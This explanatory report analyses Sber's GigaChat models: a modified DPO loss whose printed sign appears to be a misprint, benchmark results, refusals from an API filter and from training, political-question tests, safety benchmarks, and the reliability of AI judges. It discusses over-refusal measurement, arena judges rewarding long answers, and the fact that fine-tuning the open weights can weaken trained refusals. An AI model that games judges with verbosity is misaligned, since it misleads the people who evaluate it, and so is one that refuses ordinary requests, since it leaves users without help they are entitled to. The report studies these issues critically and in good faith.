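Sber changed the DPO loss for the 20B-A3B instruct 1.5 model. *GigaChat Family* argues that standard DPO widens the gap between good and bad answers without necessarily making the good ones more probable, which leads to hallucinations and instability.

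For example, suppose training has brought the log-ratio of the better answer to −2 and that of the worse answer to −10. With β at 0.1, the score difference is 0.1 × (−2) − 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371. Yet a log-ratio of −2 means that the better answer is now about one-seventh as probable as before. The loss does not ensure that the lost probability goes to other good answers.

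Sber gave the two answers separate weights and added a term for the likelihood of the better one. If R_b and R_w are the log-ratios of the better and worse answers, the formula in the paper is

loss = −log σ(β_b R_b − β_w R_w) + R_b

The paper doesn't give the values of β_b and β_w, but its aim of prioritising good answers implies that β_b is larger. The table uses β_b = 0.2 and β_w = 0.05 for illustration. It compares the example above with a more desirable outcome, in which the gap is the same but the better answer has become more probable.

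| R_b and R_w | Standard DPO | Separate weights only | With −R_b added | With +R_b added, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 and −10 | 0.371 | 0.644 | 2.644 | −1.356 |
| +2 and −6 | 0.371 | 0.403 | −1.597 | 2.403 |

Standard DPO can't tell the two outcomes apart. Separate weights give the first one little credit and the second one a lot.

The unequal weights also help with another fault that Sber found in standard DPO, which is that it ignores shared prefixes. If both answers begin with the same sentence, that sentence contributes equally to both log-ratios and the contributions cancel, so the model can become less likely to write it without raising the loss. With weights of 0.2 for the preferred answer and 0.05 for the rejected one, a fall of 1 in the sentence's log-ratio changes the score difference by −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, so the loss goes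 up.

The last term in the formula does not match its description. Sber calls it a normalised negative log-likelihood relative to a reference model, which would be −R_b. That version penalises the drop in the better answer's probability. Since the reference model is frozen, it has the same effect on training as continuing SFT on the better answers alongside DPO. The printed formula has a plus sign, which rewards the drop. If it were used as printed with β_b below 1, making the better answer less probable would always lower the loss, which could fall without limit.

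This is almost certainly a misprint, because a model trained that way would be unlikely to improve at anything. The plus sign appears in both the preprint of *GigaChat Family* and the version published in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2025, so anyone who copies the formula from either would need to change it. The printed term also lacks the normalisation. If Sber divided by the length of the answer, as is usual, a log-ratio of −2 over 100 tokens would add only 0.02 to the loss, and the term would be a small correction instead of the largest contribution in the table.

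The results for instruct 1.5 were mixed. The arena scores come from the model card, *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-v1.5 bf16*, published by ai-sage, Sber's account on Hugging Face. The other results come from the paper.

| Test | Instruct | Instruct 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard RU | 20.8 | 29.6 |
| Arena General | 41.1 | 49.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.462 | 0.393 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.764 | 0.774 |
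| HumanEval (code) | 0.329 | 0.378 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.385 | 0.441 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.411 | 0.433 |

Sber attributes the arena gains to improved alignment and says in the model card that the other metrics stayed the same. Most of them roughly did, but the MATH score fell by almost seven points. Under the rule Kutalev and Markoff applied in 2024, a drop that large would have ruled the model out. Sber doesn't discuss the drop. Perhaps the preference pairs favoured short, readable answers over the long working that competition problems need.

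There is no comparison with standard DPO on the same pairs either, so the arena scores show that preference training helped, but not whether the new loss contributed.

### DPO in GigaChat 3.1

GigaChat 3.1, released in March 2026, was the first third-generation model with a full DPO stage. Sber generated the preference pairs from the preview model's behaviour so that they would reflect real mistakes. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* describes these pairs as on-policy, but strictly they come from a predecessor, since 3.1 went through its own Stage 1.5 and SFT before DPO. They are still surely much closer to 3.1's own behaviour than the 200,000 pairs of the first 2024 trial.

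Sber ran this stage in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, as in the more common BF16. This cuts the weights of a model with 702 billion parameters from about 1,400 gigabytes to about 700. Developers often train in 16 bits and round the finished model to 8, which can reduce quality. Training directly in FP8 lets the model adjust to the rounding as it learns. Sber reports that this recovered the quality that later rounding could lose, and in some cases beat the BF16 version, but it gives no figures.

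Several other changes concern the loss and the stability of training:

- Sber also trained the model's multi-token prediction heads during DPO. These are small additions that guess further tokens in advance to speed up writing. If DPO changed the main model and left the heads alone, more of their guesses would be wrong. In the small GigaChat 3.1 Lightning, the heads raise output speed in FP8 by 17%, according to figures from ai-sage.
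- The loss includes a "weighted gamma with exponential decay over long sequences". The card doesn't define gamma, but it is presumably a weight that shrinks along the answer. At 0.999 per token, for example, the 1,000th token would count for 37% as much as the first and the 3,000th for 5%. This would stop the far end of a long answer from dominating the loss.
- Sber tuned the batch size and the "DPO contribution" more carefully. The phrase suggests that the loss still combined DPO with something else, possibly a likelihood term like the one in instruct 1.5.
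- The new stage is more robust against failures that cause loops. A Telegram post, *Sber has released two open-source MoE models*, mentions a custom metric for detecting them. Neither the post nor the card reports how often the model looped before and after.

The arena scores rose enormously.

| Arena | GigaChat 2 Max | 3 Ultra Preview | 3.1 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard Logs V3 | 64.9 | 50.5 | 90.2 |
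| Validator SBS Pollux | 54.4 | 40.1 | 83.3 |
| RU LLM Arena | 55.4 | 44.9 | 70.9 |
| Arena Hard RU | 61.7 | 39.0 | 82.1 |
| Average | 59.1 | 43.6 | 81.6 |

The preview's poor arena results are some evidence that DPO contributed to the 38 points, though not necessarily all of them. The preview lost to the older GigaChat 2 Max on every arena, although its average on the card's knowledge, mathematics and coding tests was slightly higher. GigaChat 2 had gone through DPO and the preview hadn't, at least not fully, so the missing stage is a plausible cause of the losses.

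But Sber changed the data at the same time, including the Stage 1.5 material and the guidelines on style and formatting, and some of these changes clearly had an effect. The score on T-Math, a test of Russian mathematics problems, doubled from 0.145 to 0.296, and MATH 500 rose from 0.784 to 0.892. DPO on general preferences is unlikely to explain these gains, especially given the MATH result in instruct 1.5. Better mathematics would also help the model win some arena comparisons.

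Lightning, which got the same new data and DPO changes, better shows what raised arena scores. Its arena average rose from 19.3 to 51.2, while its MMLU scores fell slightly, from 0.683 to 0.680 on the Russian version and from 0.740 to 0.730 on the English version. Most of the gain therefore probably came from how the model answers rather than how much it knows. DPO could explain this, but the new style guidelines could explain it equally well, because SFT on cleaner and better formatted answers would also improve a judge's ratings.

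## Refusals, safety and the measurement of helpfulness

GigaChat's refusals can come from the model or from software around it. A model learns to refuse in training, for instance because trainers considered safety when they chose between answers for SFT. Sber's API, through which other programs use GigaChat, also includes what *GigaChat Family* calls a "censorship filter". Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without this filter.

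### The filter and Sber's default instructions

The paper devotes one sentence to the filter, in its ethics statement, and gives the filter's purpose as mitigating inappropriate content. The same statement says the research should not contribute to censorship or to infringing the right to access information, which is a little awkward given the filter.

Sber's *API Reference*, an English guide for developers that covers early versions of GigaChat, doesn't mention a content filter or list an error code for blocked content. Replies include a field for the reason an answer ended, which could flag a blocked request, but the only value in the guide is "stop", for a normal ending. A readme on GitVerse, a Russian code-hosting site, describes a Python library for the GigaChat API with an optional setting, profanity_check, that turns on profanity filtering. This filter is probably separate from any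 that blocks political topics, though Sber could be using one system for both.

GigaChat 3.1 also comes with written instructions from Sber, which its chat template places before every conversation. The MERA entry for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* reproduces this template, the code that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. In the instructions, Sber tells the model that GigaChat answers safely and in accordance with Russian law while trying to help the user. Sber also sets an order of priority: its own instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's requests. Sber doesn't list forbidden topics, so the model has to infer what safety and the law require. Russia has punished "discrediting" its armed forces since 2022, so the instruction about the law could easily affect answers on the war in Ukraine.

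People who run the open weights can edit or delete this message, or put their own text in the top-priority slot. Trained refusals are harder to remove, though further fine-tuning, which Sber's MIT licence allows, can weaken them. The weights don't include the filter, so a company that builds a public chatbot on them has to add its own moderation. Researchers can also see how the model answers questions that Sber's service would block.

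### Political questions

Three outside tests accessed GigaChat in different ways, and together they suggest that the filter causes most refusals of political questions. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues at Ghent University asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures. *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes a test of the public chat assistant that Meduza itself calls unscientific. In *Iva's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Iva put sensitive questions to downloaded weights.

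| Test | What it reached | Requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noels and colleagues | GigaChat Max Preview, apparently through the API | "Tell me about" each figure, in English and Russian | 7.5% in English, 33.5% in Russian |
| Meduza | the public chat assistant | 10 published questions, in Russian | 8 |
| Iva | the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | 21 questions, each in English and Russian | 2 in English, 3 in Russian |

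Noels and colleagues sort refusals into three types by their form. An error refusal is an error message in place of an answer. A canned refusal is a stock text, which they identified by its identical wording for many different people. They count every other refusal as generated. They take error and canned refusals as signs of an outside filter, and attribute generated refusals to training.

Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were canned. In Russian, 33.2% of its replies were canned refusals and 0.3% were generated ones. In English, all of its refusals were canned. GPT-4o refused 0.8% of the Russian requests and DeepSeek 1%, while YandexGPT, the other Russian model in the study, refused 27%.

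This is good evidence of a filter but weaker evidence about training. A model can also learn a stock phrase if its training examples repeat one. If the filter acts before the model answers, nobody sees whether the model would have refused.

The exchanges Meduza published point even more strongly to a filter. GigaChat's stock reply was that discussion of certain topics is "temporarily restricted". At one point the service asked the journalist to log in with a Sber account. At another it asked the journalist to wait an hour because sensitive topics had come up repeatedly, which suggests that software was counting them.

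GigaChat refused to tell a journalist what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. But when the journalist asked about the "Tank Man" photograph without naming the square, it described the army's violence against the demonstrators. The filter probably reacted to the wording of the question, because a filter that checked answers for the topic should have caught the second answer.

The Ghent prompts contained little besides a name, yet GigaChat refused 38% of requests about Russian-born figures, 29% about African-born figures and 16% about figures born in the United States. The filter probably also reacts to what the model writes about wars and coups, or uses a classifier that recognises sensitive people, since Sber is unlikely to have drawn up a long blacklist of African politicians.

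When GigaChat did answer, it wasn't especially evasive. Noels and colleagues also checked whether models left out crimes that at least 80% of the models mentioned. For Russian-born figures, GigaChat left out such crimes in 8.5% of cases in English, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4o. But the comparison covers only 47 people and excludes GigaChat's refusals, which may well have concerned the most sensitive cases.

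When run from its downloaded weights, GigaChat refused only 5 of 42 requests. Iva used Anthropic's Claude to write the questions and analyse the answers. Three of GigaChat's Russian answers and none of its English ones showed a pro-Russian bias, compared with three Russian answers and one English answer from GPT-4o. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party in 19 of 21 answers about China, in both English and Chinese.

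This was a quick check with a single AI judge, and the model and the questions differed from those in the press test. The gap between 5 refusals in 42 and 8 in 10 therefore doesn't measure the effect of the filter. To measure it, someone would have to send the same questions to the API and to the weights of the same version.

An episode from August 2025 suggests that Sber can change the service quickly. According to Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025), a pro-war blogger asked GigaChat for objective, independent media. It listed outlets, including Meduza, that the Russian authorities have labelled "foreign agents" or banned. Journalists at The Bell, another independent outlet, got similar recommendations and published them. A day later, they found that GigaChat was recommending the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti.

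A day is very little time to retrain and test a large model, so Sber more likely changed the filter, the default instructions or the sources that GigaChat searches. Some of the difference could also be chance, since a model's answers vary between attempts. Neither article includes a comment from Sber.

All of these tests concern politics, so they don't measure how often GigaChat refuses to help with weapons, fraud or self-harm, where most people would want it to.

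### What ruHHH measures

The safety scores Sber does publish come mainly from ruHHH, the MERA test in which a model chooses the better of two answers. The table gives the scores for its three parts, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

| Model | Honest | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B-A3B base | 0.574 (35) | 0.593 (35) | 0.552 (32) |
| 20B-A3B instruct | 0.689 (42) | 0.780 (46) | 0.759 (44) |
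| 20B-A3B instruct 1.5 | 0.689 (42) | 0.831 (49) | 0.793 (46) |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.803 (49) | 0.831 (49) | 0.948 (55) |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 0.820 (50) | 0.864 (51) | 0.931 (54) |
| Humans | 0.705 (43) | 0.797 (47) | 0.948 (55) |

The counts follow from the scores, which fit a test with 61 questions on honesty, 59 on helpfulness and 58 on harmlessness. The overall scores confirm these sizes. For 3.1 Ultra, 155 correct answers out of 178 give 0.871, the overall score in its MERA entry.

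*GigaChat Family* suggests that DPO may help the model recognise helpful behaviour, citing a 7% gain from the instruct version to instruct 1.5, which is three more questions out of 59 (from 46 to 49). With so few questions, a score of 46 has an uncertainty range of roughly 66% to 87%, so the gain could easily be chance.

An earlier leaderboard entry makes the evidence for an effect of DPO look even weaker. In MERA's *GigaChat-20B-A3B* (2024), nominally the same instruct model got 47 helpfulness questions right instead of 46, and 41 harmlessness questions instead of 44. Two scores for one model can therefore differ by as much as the supposed effect of DPO, perhaps because Sber tested slightly different versions or settings.

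The effect of SFT is much clearer. The base model scored close to chance, and the instruct version answered 12 more harmlessness questions and 11 more helpfulness questions correctly, though some of that gain probably comes from handling the answer format better.

The test leaves little room for the strongest models to improve. GigaChat 2 MAX matched the human score on harmlessness, and 3.1 Ultra scored one question lower, a difference too small to be meaningful.

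More basically, ruHHH doesn't measure refusals, because the model chooses between given answers and doesn't write its own. Suppose a question shows a request for help breaking into a house, with one answer that gives instructions and one that declines. A model could correctly pick the refusal and still give instructions when a user makes the same request. It could also pick the right answer every time and still refuse harmless requests in conversation.

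The test settings make refusals even less likely. In the entry for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the instructions require the model to output only its answer, without explanations or apologies.

Measuring refusals requires both requests that the model should refuse and harmless requests that look risky, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. If a test included only the first kind, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* lists 15 tests of the finished assistant, and none is mainly about safety or refusals.

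### Hate speech and ethics tests

MERA has two other tests related to safety. In ruHateSpeech, the model reads a remark about a group of people and picks the less offensive of two replies. MERA's *GigaChat Lite* (2024) gives results for a small, 7-billion-parameter model that Sber offered through its API in July 2024. The table compares it with 3.1 Ultra, and the numbers of questions are again derived from the scores.

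| ruHateSpeech group | Questions | GigaChat Lite | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 108 | 0.759 | 0.907 |
| Men | 35 | 0.800 | 0.714 |
| LGBT people | 17 | 0.706 | 0.941 |
| Nationalities | 37 | 0.730 | 0.892 |
| Migrants | 7 | 0.429 | 0.857 |
| Other | 61 | 0.869 | 0.902 |
| All | 265 | 0.774 | 0.879 |

The newer model is clearly better overall, as expected for one with a hundred times as many parameters. The changes for individual groups mean much less. The score for migrants doubled because the model answered six questions correctly instead of three, and the fall for men comes from three questions. As in ruHHH, the model chooses between ready-made replies, so the test doesn't show whether it would write something offensive itself.

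In ruEthics, the model reads about someone's action and judges whether it was correct, good or ethical. MERA compares these judgements with human labels for five standards: virtue, law, morality, justice and utilitarianism. The score is a correlation from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in both the judgements and the labels, a correlation of 0.4 means the two match 70% of the time.

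GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored between 0.35 and 0.51 on the 15 combinations of question and standard. GigaChat Lite scored between −0.35 and −0.20, so its judgements tended to be the opposite of the human ones. Negative scores on every combination look more like the result of mixing up which answer stood for "yes" than of inverted moral judgement, especially since the open 20B-A3B model scored between 0.25 and 0.40 a few months later.

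The correlations are modest even for 3.1 Ultra, which ranked 65th on ruEthics but 22nd overall on MERA. A low correlation doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe, because people also disagree about whether an unlawful act can be good. It also doesn't show how the model would respond if a user asked for help with such an act.

### Can AI judges measure helpfulness?

Sber relies far more on arena scores than on ruHHH to measure helpfulness. Arenas at least test answers the model wrote itself, but the scores are only as reliable as the judge. The AI judges Kutalev and Markoff tried in 2024 agreed with people no more often than chance.

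A simple calculation shows what such a judge would do to an arena score. Suppose people would prefer the tested model in a share p of comparisons, and the judge agrees with people with probability a, making its mistakes at random. The model's score is then

score = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

If *a* is 0.5, every model scores 50%. If *a* is 0.75, a model that people prefer 80% of the time scores 65%, and no model can score above 75%.

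A judge that was as unreliable as those of 2024 and made random mistakes therefore couldn't have given GigaChat 3.1 its score of 82.1 on Arena Hard RU. Either the newer judges agree with people much more often, or their mistakes consistently favour certain answers, such as long and neatly formatted ones. The arena scores can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce large and stable gains.

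Work on POLLUX, a benchmark that rates Russian-language answers on many separate criteria, somewhat supports the first explanation. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) compares AI judges with human experts, whose agreement with one another reached 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on a fairly large group of criteria, and the paper concludes that it could judge those criteria without human help.

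The benchmark's own judge models, also called POLLUX, agreed well with the experts, but not well enough to be used without them. They did best on criteria with a reference answer, which suggests they may be more useful for factual questions than for open-ended conversation, where no reference answer exists. The paper recommends validating any judge again before using it on new criteria.

These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the judges then chose between two answers instead of rating one answer on separate criteria. Still, they make it likely that a good judge from 2025 or later does better than chance. Whether this applies to Sber's scores depends on which judges it used. The card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports a rise from 37.75 to 65.21 on Pollux without naming the judge.

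Arenas can also be a poor guide to safety. A judge that scores helpfulness will usually prefer an answer to a refusal, even when the refusal was right. If developers choose models mainly by arena scores, they may end up with models that refuse too rarely.

### Long answers

One possible bias is that judges prefer longer answers, and *GigaChat Family* acknowledges in its limitations section that Sber aligned the models to write "long and aesthetically pleasing chat responses", which some users might find verbose or less practical. This affects how to read the arena gains of instruct 1.5, though Sber presents it as a matter of taste. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a model that always writes more will win 70% of its comparisons with an equally good opponent.

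The preference for detail continued in later models. In the default message for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber tells the model that GigaChat gives detailed answers to complex and open questions. In a rough comparison using the Ghent study, GigaChat Max Preview's descriptions of politicians were about 40% longer than GPT-4o's on average, but six of the other twelve models wrote even more. Long answers were therefore common among chat models at the time, and an arena opponent might have given them too.

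Sber could measure how much length contributes to the scores by comparing only pairs of similar length, or by adjusting the scores statistically for the difference. It could also ask people to do a task with each model's answer and record whether they succeed. This would cost more than using an AI judge, but a long answer would score well only if the extra text helped.
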